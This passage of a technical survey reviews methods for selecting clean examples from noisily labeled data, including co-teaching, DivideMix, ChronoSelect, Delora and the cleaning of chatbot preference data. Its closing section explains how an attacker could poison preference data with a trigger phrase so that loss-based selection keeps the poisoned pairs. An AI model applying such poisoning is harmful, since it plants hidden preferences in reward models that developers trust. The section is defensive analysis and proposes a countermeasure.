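Repetition added more than ten points at 40% systematic noise but only half a point at 20%. With 30% random errors, five rounds were no better than training on everything. (For 70% random errors, the one-round figure in the paper is 93.91%, higher than for training on clean examples only, and is probably a misprint.)

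Precision declines over the rounds of iterative noisy cross-validation, but selecting from all the data in each round can make the selection cleaner. Shen and Sanghavi showed this with an image generator trained on 70% handwritten digits and 30% pictures of clothing. Digits made up 78% of the selection after one round and 97% after five, though telling digits from clothes is easier than finding a wrong label. On a mixture of faces and objects, the corresponding share rose less steadily, from 76% to 94%, with a dip in the fourth round.

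A different kind of repetition is to retrain a model on its own predicted labels. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) considers two classes separated by a flat boundary, with labels flipped at random. The first model can correctly classify many of the mislabeled points that lie far from the boundary, so its predictions contain fewer errors than the given labels. Das and colleagues prove that retraining on these predictions improves accuracy on new data if the flip rate is close enough to 50% and the number of examples is within a certain range. In a simulation, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were far apart but didn't help when they were close together.

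Das and colleagues also tried keeping only the examples whose predicted and given labels match. Noisy cross-validation uses the same rule, but its predictions come from a model that has not trained on those examples. Retraining on the matching examples improved accuracy by 6.4% on CIFAR-100 with labels that they had randomized to protect privacy. The proof covers only retraining on all the predictions, so the support for selecting examples is experimental. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) extends the theory to several rounds of retraining and derives the best way to combine given and predicted labels in each round.

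### Co-teaching on the selected examples

After the last round of noisy cross-validation, Chen and colleagues train two new networks by co-teaching. For the first 40 of 200 epochs, or 80 if many candidates remain, each mini-batch consists of 128 images from the selected set. After that, they add up to 64 of the remaining candidates to each mini-batch. Each network keeps no more images for its partner than before, so any candidate it keeps takes a place that could have gone to an image from the selected set.

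Suppose the selected set contains 25,000 images, 90% of them clean, and the candidate set contains another 25,000, 10% of them clean. After the first ten epochs, each network keeps 115 of the 128 selected images in a mini-batch. When the candidates join, the mini-batch grows to 192 images, and the network still keeps 115. About 121 images in a typical mini-batch are then clean, so the network keeps slightly fewer images than there are clean ones. Han and colleagues' tests of the drop rate suggest that keeping too few images is safer than keeping too many.

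Noisy cross-validation also provides the drop rate that co-teaching needs, which is 1 minus the estimated precision of the selected set. A poor estimate would make co-teaching drop the wrong number of examples. After a single pass at 40% asymmetric noise, the formula for symmetric noise overestimates precision, so co-teaching would keep 125 of the 128 selected images, although about 40 of them have wrong labels.

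These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs with ResNet-32:

| Noise | Co-teaching alone | Noisy cross-validation, then co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 89.05% | 89.71% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 82.12% | 84.78% |
| Symmetric, 80% | 16.21% | 52.27% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 84.55% | 86.04% |

The combination matters most at 80% noise, where co-teaching alone did little better than guessing and much worse than Decoupling, which reached 36.90%. Co-teaching seems to need a certain share of correct labels to get started, and the selection provides it. The gain under asymmetric noise is less certain because co-teaching's results had a standard deviation of 2.81 points, nearly twice the improvement. The combination's results varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points.

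The experiment doesn't show how much each part of the method contributes to the gain. Chen and colleagues did not train an ordinary network on the selected set, so it's unclear how much co-teaching still helps once the data are fairly clean. They also don't report accuracy when examples are selected in one round instead of four, or when the candidates are never added to training. Some of the gain might come from the drop rate, which strongly affected accuracy in Han and colleagues' tests.

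### Intersections and unions

Two selectors can also work side by side. The final selection can be their intersection, which contains the examples that both accept, or their union, which contains the examples that at least one accepts. Suppose each selector accepts 80% of clean examples and 10% of mislabeled ones. With 500 clean and 500 mislabeled images, the results are:

| Rule | Errors of the two selectors | Clean kept | Mislabeled kept | Precision | Recall |
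|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One selector | – | 400 | 50 | 89% | 80% |
| Intersection | Independent | 320 | 5 | 98% | 64% |
| Union | Independent | 480 | 95 | 83% | 96% |
| Intersection or union | Identical | 400 | 50 | 89% | 80% |

If the selectors make identical errors, combining them changes nothing. If their errors are independent, taking the intersection of their selections removes nearly all the wrong labels but loses more than a third of the clean images. Taking the union keeps almost all the clean images but lets through nearly twice as many wrong labels as a single selector. The consensus filter of Brodley and Friedl is a union, because it discards an example only if every classifier rejects it.

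Real selectors fall between these extremes. Suppose that, of the 50 mislabeled images each selector accepts, 25 are systematic errors that both accept and the other 25 are independent. The intersection then keeps about 26 mislabeled images instead of 5, nearly all of them systematic errors, and its precision is 92% instead of 98%.

Many methods that combine selectors use one of these two rules. ITEM takes an intersection by requiring every expert to accept an example. Pan and colleagues' confidence tracking takes the union of its selections and another selector's. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* also uses a union. It accepts an image if the network's prediction is close enough to the label, or if the image's ten nearest neighbors all have the same label and their predictions are close enough to it on average.

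Iterative noisy cross-validation selects every image that passes at least one round, so its recall rises over the rounds while its precision slips. When co-teaching trains on the selected set, an image's label must first have matched a held-out prediction, and the image must then have a small loss. Once the candidate images are added to the training set, a small loss is enough.

### DivideMix: discarding the label but keeping the image

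A rejected picture of a cat labeled "dog" is still a picture of a cat. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, therefore discard only the label and treat the picture as unlabeled data. (This Li is not the lead author of *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*.) Their method builds on semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on labeled and unlabeled examples together. After a warm-up on all the data, every epoch goes as follows:

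1. Two networks each compute their loss on every training example.
2. For each network, the program fits two bell curves to the losses and calculates the probability w that an example belongs to the curve with the lower average.
3. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the others lose them. Each network trains on the division that comes from its partner's losses.
4. For an example that keeps its label, the training target is a mixture of the given label, with weight w, and the network's own prediction, with weight 1 − w.
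5. For an example without a label, the target is the average of both networks' predictions.
6. The program sharpens the targets by squaring each probability and rescaling, blends pairs of images and their targets, and trains the network on the blends.

Suppose the two networks give the mislabeled cat picture probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for cat, and the rest to dog. The average for cat is 0.7, which sharpening raises to 0.84, so the network is trained mostly to call the picture a cat. If the picture had kept its label with w at 0.55, and the network had given cat a probability of 0.95, the target after sharpening would be 0.64 dog and 0.36 cat. The wrong label would still do harm, but less than a target of 1 for dog would. DivideMix also divides the examples again in every epoch, so a wrong label accepted in one epoch can be discarded in a later one.

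The division doesn't require an estimate of the noise rate, but it works only if the losses form two distinguishable groups. Under asymmetric noise, the networks quickly become overconfident during the warm-up. Most losses then fall close to zero, and the two curves no longer separate clean from mislabeled examples. Li and colleagues penalize confident predictions during the warm-up to keep the losses spread out.

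With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix ended at 92.1% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for Chen and colleagues' iterative method and 72.3% for standard training. With 80% symmetric noise, DivideMix reached 92.9% and Co-teaching+ reached 45.5%. Only 72% of the labels were wrong in this second test, because Li and colleagues replaced 80% of them with random labels that could be correct. When 80% of the labels were wrong, DivideMix's best accuracy fell from 93.2% to 79.8%.

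Li and colleagues also tested simpler versions:

| Version | CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Full DivideMix | 92.1% | 59.6% |
| One network, which divides the data for itself | 90.6% | 56.3% |
| Kept labels used without mixing in predictions | 86.3% | 58.2% |
| One network with standard semi-supervised training | 85.2% | 53.9% |

Under asymmetric noise, softening the kept labels improved results by nearly six points, far more than adding the second network did. Small-loss selection keeps more wrong labels under this kind of noise, so it helps not to trust the kept labels completely.

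None of these versions leaves out the rejected images, so the comparison doesn't show how much those images contribute. Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the weight of the loss on unlabeled images, and for CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric or 20% symmetric noise, the best weight was zero. Rejected images still had some influence in those settings because the program blends them into the labeled ones. At higher noise levels and on CIFAR-100, the weight was between 25 and 150.

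*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) compares full DivideMix with training on only the examples selected using its loss curves. On CIFAR-10 with noise closely related to the loss, this selection was the cleanest of three but gave the lowest accuracy, 77.40%, against 79.69% and 81.86% for the others. Full DivideMix reached 84.78%, or 83.68% with its training time limited to about that of the best selection rule. The rejected images can't account for all of the extra accuracy, because full DivideMix also blends images and uses two networks. Still, the result shows that a very clean selection can leave out too much.

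DivideMix, which combines selection with semi-supervised learning, has become the standard design in this field. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) calls this combination the dominant approach. But DivideMix selects examples by their loss, and *HamBR* (2026) points out that this still lets borderline errors and confident mistakes into the clean set.

Several later methods change how they use the rejected examples. *XMix* takes new labels from an image's neighbors instead of averaging the networks' predictions. When an image's label disagrees with the prediction, *SelectMix* (2025) blends the image with a reliable one of the predicted class and keeps part of the given label in the target.

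New labels can't help with a picture that belongs to none of the classes, such as a teapot in a collection of cats and dogs. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* looks for such pictures by comparing the network's predictions for two altered copies of each one. If the predictions differ widely, the method teaches the network only that the picture does not belong to the class with the lowest predicted probability.

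### A third group for doubtful examples

DivideMix has to put every example into one of two groups, although many are hard to place. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ChronoSelect*, add a third group for examples near the boundary between classes. (This is not the Wang of *SemiNLL*.)

ChronoSelect makes a slightly altered and a heavily altered copy of each image. For each copy, it stores four running averages of the network's predictions, from the earliest stage of training to the most recent. The newest average changes more slowly as training continues, and at epoch 99 it combines 96% of its old value with 4% of the latest prediction. The older averages are gradually updated from the newer ones. The method then sorts the examples by whether the loss on the given label falls from each stage to the next and whether the predictions for the two copies agree at all four stages.

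| Group | Loss falls at every stage | The two copies agree | How training uses the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | At all four stages | Ordinary cross-entropy loss on the given label |
| Boundary | Yes | Not at all stages | A more cautious loss on the given label |
| Noisy | No | Either | No label; the two networks learn to give similar predictions |

The cautious loss is (1 − p^0.7)/0.7, where p is the probability of the given label. When p is 0.01, the loss is 1.37, compared with 4.6 for cross-entropy, and it never exceeds 1.43. A badly fitting label therefore has much less influence on the weights than it would under cross-entropy.

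The tests don't require a noise rate, but a husky on snow labeled "wolf" could pass both of them and count as clean.

Wang and colleagues measured what each group adds, using instance-dependent noise:

| Training uses | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, without selection | 83.53% | 68.03% | 63.50% | 49.06% |
| Clean group only | 94.11% | 92.45% | 74.58% | 71.17% |
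| Clean and noisy groups | 94.73% | 93.29% | 76.82% | 73.89% |
| All three groups | 96.78% | 96.09% | 80.34% | 78.32% |

Selection alone accounts for most of the improvement over standard training. Using the noisy group without its labels adds 0.6 to 2.7 points, and using the boundary group adds another 2.1 to 4.4. The boundary examples, used with their given labels and a cautious loss, therefore helped more than the noisy examples did without labels. But the third row leaves out the boundary examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether keeping them as a separate group is better than adding them to the clean or noisy group.

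## Results on real label errors in images and text

In most experiments so far, researchers corrupted the labels themselves. With natural errors, they usually have only a rough estimate of the noise rate and can't compute label precision or recall, so they compare methods by accuracy on a separate test set with checked labels.

### Image data sets with natural errors

Clothing1M's labels come from shopping sites, and WebVision's come from image searches. A shop's page may name a garment that the picture doesn't show, and a search for an animal may return a toy or a logo. Some of these pictures belong to none of the classes, and a transition matrix can't represent them because it only covers examples whose true class is in the dataset. Food-101 has 1,000 photographs of each of 101 dishes. Its makers checked the 250 test images of each dish by hand but left errors in the 750 training images.

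CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N pair the CIFAR images with labels that Wei's group collected from crowdworkers. Every training image also has a trusted label, so researchers can check directly whether the selected examples are labeled correctly. Selection clearly helped on both data sets in the confidence-tracking experiments.

The evidence from web images is weaker. Chen and colleagues tested their combination of iterative noisy cross-validation and co-teaching on the first 50 of WebVision's 1,000 classes. They ran two rounds of selection instead of four and deleted one image for every ten selected. The test images came from the validation sets of WebVision and ILSVRC12, the ImageNet collection with the same classes.

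| Method | WebVision | ILSVRC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss correction | 61.12% | 57.36% |
| Decoupling | 62.54% | 58.26% |
| MentorNet | 63.00% | 57.80% |
| Co-teaching | 63.58% | 61.48% |
| Iterative cross-validation, then co-teaching | 65.24% | 61.60% |

Each validation set has 50 images per class, or 2,500 in this test. The combination therefore classified about 40 more WebVision images correctly than co-teaching alone, but only about three more ILSVRC12 images. Each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, and Chen and colleagues don't report the variation between runs for this experiment. They also didn't include standard training in the comparison, so the results don't show how much any of these methods improved on training on all the data.

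The method flagged plainly wrong labels in WebVision. On CIFAR-10 with the original labels, it picked out oddities such as a bird on a toy car. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many errors the method missed.

### Scores that papers reuse

Ji and colleagues compared Jump-teaching, which trains one network on choices from an earlier epoch, with nine older methods on four test sets. These are most of their results as printed:

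| Method | Clothing1M | Food-101 | WebVision | ILSVRC12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDR | 66.59% | 86.36% | 62.84% | 61.85% |
| MentorNet | 67.25% | 81.25% | 63.00% | 57.66% |
| Decoupling | 67.65% | 83.73% | 62.54% | 57.26% |
| Co-teaching | 67.94% | 78.88% | 63.58% | 61.22% |
| Co-teaching+ | 63.83% | 76.89% | 61.18% | 58.74% |
| JoCoR | 69.06% | 84.04% | 63.33% | 58.76% |
| CoDis | 71.60% | 86.13% | 63.80% | 62.29% |
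| Jump-teaching | 71.93% | 86.67% | 75.60% | 71.66% |

Co-teaching seems to do poorly on Food-101. It scored 7.5 points lower than CDR, which keeps every example, and almost 5 points lower than Decoupling, which ignores the given label when selecting examples. It also scored lower than APL, a robust loss function that reached 82.17%.

But the Food-101 column probably contains a mistake. Ji and colleagues follow the setup of a 2023 comparison that tested the same nine methods, and 52 of the 54 scores they print for these methods match the earlier ones to the second decimal. The other two, the Food-101 scores of co-teaching and Decoupling, are swapped. The 2023 comparison gives 83.73% for co-teaching and 78.88% for Decoupling. The two tables list these methods in opposite order, so someone probably forgot to swap the numbers when rearranging the methods. With 83.73%, co-teaching is still behind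 CDR but ahead of APL, MentorNet and Decoupling.

The WebVision scores for MentorNet, Decoupling and co-teaching are older still. They are identical to those Chen and colleagues published in 2019, as are the top-5 scores, which count a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's five most probable. Separate training runs would almost never reproduce all six scores exactly, so later researchers almost certainly copied them. Ji and colleagues don't mention this. The ILSVRC12 scores differ slightly from those of 2019, and their source is unclear.

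The three matching figures therefore come from one measurement and don't corroborate each other. Jump-teaching's 12-point lead over co-teaching on WebVision is also hard to interpret, because it compares a newly trained network with reused results from 2019. The networks may differ too, since Ji and colleagues name InceptionV2 and Chen and colleagues used Inception-ResNet v2. A standard training run under the new conditions would show how much of the lead comes from the method, but the comparison doesn't include one.

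Jump-teaching was the best method in the table, but not the best overall. In the 2023 comparison, DivideMix reached 74.76% on Clothing1M, 86.73% on Food-101 and 77.32% on WebVision, all higher than Jump-teaching's results. DivideMix is more elaborate, with two networks and further training on the rejected images, so comparing the two isn't a direct test of their selection rules.

The medical benchmark did include standard training, and co-teaching was less accurate than it on all three data sets with real errors.

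### Text classification

Co-teaching also did poorly on natural errors in text. In *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, to classify texts. (This is not the Yuan of *Late Stopping*.) With 20% or 40% artificial noise on five data sets, co-teaching beat ordinary fine-tuning in 24 of 28 settings, usually by less than two points. On three data sets with natural errors, it was worse each time:

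| Data set | Wrong labels | Ordinary fine-tuning | Co-teaching | Delora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 50.37% | 49.80% | 46.47% | 60.12% |
| Yorùbá | 33.28% | 67.02% | 66.23% | 78.56% |
| AlleNoise | 15.00% | 65.75% | 65.32% | 76.28% |

A shortage of data may be part of the reason. The Hausa set has only 2,045 training texts, so dropping half of them leaves about 1,000. AlleNoise has about 400,000, and the loss there was less than half a point.

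Delora, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, separates selection from the training of the final classifier. It uses LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a language model. Fine-tuning changes the adapters and leaves the original weights fixed. Delora works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model with two adapters, one meant for clean examples and one for mislabeled ones. A penalty lets the clean adapter change quickly at first and restrains it later. The noisy adapter has the opposite schedule.
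2. After two epochs, also train the adapters to distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. The "correct" examples are those on which GPT-4o, a larger language model, gives the same label as the data set. The "wrong" ones have randomly replaced labels.
3. Keep an example if its loss is lower with the clean adapter than with the noisy one.
4. Ask GPT-4o to relabel the rejected examples, then train a new classifier on the selected and relabeled examples.

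The schedule relies on the memorization effect. The clean adapter learns mostly while the model picks up shared patterns, and the noisy adapter learns later, when the model starts to fit individual wrong labels. Each example's loss under the noisy adapter then serves as its threshold. An example with a loss of 0.9 under the clean adapter is kept if its loss under the noisy adapter is 1.4, but not if that loss is 0.5. This rule doesn't require a noise rate.

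The schedule is essential. On Trec, a set of questions sorted into six types, accuracy at 20% symmetric noise was 82.27% for two adapters without the penalties, 95.20% for a single adapter, and 98.46% for full Delora.

Because the final classifier plays no part in selection, its mistakes can't influence which examples it trains on. But the clean adapter still learns from the noisy labels, so it can pick up any systematic error that a model learns early.

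GPT-4o also contributes much of the gain. On Trec with 40% asymmetric noise, Delora reached 97.40%, against 87.40% for ordinary fine-tuning. Without the relabeled examples it reached 91.53%, so relabeling accounts for about six of the ten points. On SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades, GPT-4o scored 70.51% without fine-tuning, while Llama scored 58.05% after fine-tuning on correct labels. GPT-4o therefore adds knowledge that the training set doesn't contain. Yuan and colleagues don't break down the gain this way for the three data sets with natural errors.

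Yuan and colleagues' small-loss baseline was surprisingly weak. At 40% symmetric or asymmetric noise on Trec, SST-5 and SST-2, between 59% and 62% of the examples it selected had correct labels, about the same as selecting at random. This label precision was much higher in the image experiments. Yuan and colleagues' plots show the model fitting clean examples first, so the losses should have helped to identify clean examples early in training. The baseline may have measured the losses too late.

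### Preference data

Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences between two responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses the standard loss for this:

loss = −ln σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other response),

where σ turns the difference into a probability. If the difference is 2, the loss is 0.13. If the label is wrong and the pair is the other way round, the loss is 2.13. Small-loss selection can therefore work on preference data without any change.

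The task is harder than classifying images because each pair has only one possible wrong label, so two models can easily agree on it. Many pairs also have no clearly right answer, so it is often debatable whether a label is wrong.

This makes noise estimates hard to interpret. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan (not the Pan who developed confidence tracking), Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five preference data sets. It flagged 1.44% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. A model that guesses between two labels disagrees with about half of them, so the SHP figure may mean that the model could hardly predict people's preferences, not that nearly half the labels are wrong.

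Pan and colleagues also tested co-teaching on three data sets that Cleanlab had rated as fairly clean. They divided responses into two classes by rating, flipped 20% of the labels and trained a small network on a language model's representation of each response. The table shows the mean squared error on unaltered test data, where lower is better. SelectiveRM is their own method.

| Data set | Standard training | Co-teaching | SelectiveRM |
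|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.057 |

Co-teaching's improvement was between 15% and 31% of SelectiveRM's. All the methods stopped training early, which limits memorization and may have left co-teaching with less to correct.

SelectiveRM also selects examples, by comparing each label with the model's predictions for responses of similar meaning and leaving out the labels that fit worst. Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate determines how many to leave out. When Pan and colleagues made the method use every example, the error on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.057 to 0.072. They argue that real preference errors depend on the content of the response, but the label flips in this test depended at most on the class.

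### Difficult pairs

Selection can also help for reasons that have little to do with wrong labels. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used a procedure much like noisy cross-validation. They split the preference data in half, trained a model on each half and computed its loss on the other. They did this three times, averaged each pair's losses and kept the pairs with the lowest averages. They then trained the final model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favor the preferred responses without a separate reward model.

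Training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, instead of all of it, raised Llama-3-8B's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 15.5% to 25.3%. Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9%. Part of these gains may come from length, since the method tends to produce longer responses. After correcting for length, the gains were 6.7 points for Llama-3-8B and 12 points for Mistral-7B.

Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the difficult pairs were not mislabeled. When they flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, performance didn't recover. This is good evidence that most of those labels were right, but a substantial minority could still be wrong. If 30% of the hardest pairs were mislabeled, flipping all of them would leave 70% wrong. The test also used a small data set known for its high quality. Difficult pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which has known labeling errors.

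Results from models of different sizes support their view better. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Wrong labels should harm both models, but the larger one may be able to learn from subtle, correct comparisons. Discarding difficult clean examples seems to have helped these smaller language models, although it usually hurts image classifiers.

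### Judges from outside the data

A model used to judge labels can avoid a data set's errors if it was not trained on that data set. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways to clean preference data. One method trained eight reward models on the data set and removed the pairs they fitted worst. Other methods used a committee of six publicly available reward models. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the final chatbot's responses.

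| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Models trained on the same data, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip the label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the best score on all four data sets, and flipping the labels was worse each time. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the pairs the committee rejected in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them, and flipping the label doesn't fix a poor prompt.

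The unanimous committee in the last row removes only some of the pairs that a majority would, so its score should usually lie between the scores for no cleaning and majority removal. On PKU-SafeRLHF it was far below both, so scores may vary a good deal from one training run to the next. The table doesn't measure this variation. The committee and the final judge are also all reward models, so they may share preferences that people don't have.

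Other methods keep doubtful pairs but give them less influence. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* weights the training data, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a function that weights each pair.

### Labels that an attacker chooses

The researchers added artificial errors in these experiments but weren't trying to defeat the selector. An attacker can choose which examples to mislabel and make the errors follow a pattern. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail if wrong labels imitate the patterns in clean data.

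Both the small-loss theory and noisy cross-validation assume that, within a true class, label errors are unrelated to the content of the example. An attacker violates this assumption deliberately, but it also failed by accident in the example of the wolves on snow.

Suppose an attacker contributed 1,000 of the 20,000 pairs in a preference data set. In each of these pairs, the worse response contains a certain phrase and is labeled "preferred". A random split puts about 500 of them in each half. A model trained on either half can learn that the phrase marks the preferred response, and it will then have a low loss on the attacker's pairs in the other half. Keeping the 10,000 pairs with the lowest loss could keep all 1,000 of the attacker's pairs, which would double their share from 5% to 10%. Co-teaching has the same weakness, because both networks see the phrase and can learn the same rule.

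The attacker only needs to control most of the examples that contain the phrase, not most of the data set or even most of a class. An attacker who can change labels but not add examples could instead use an existing pattern, for instance by labeling airplanes above the sea as ships.

Iterative trimmed loss minimization has a guarantee against arbitrary wrong outputs, but only for linear regression with enough clean data. A more practical defense is a committee of reward models that never trained on the attacker's pairs. The committee has not learned to favor the phrase, so it can still reject the worse responses. It loses this advantage if its members trained on public data that also contains the attacker's pairs.
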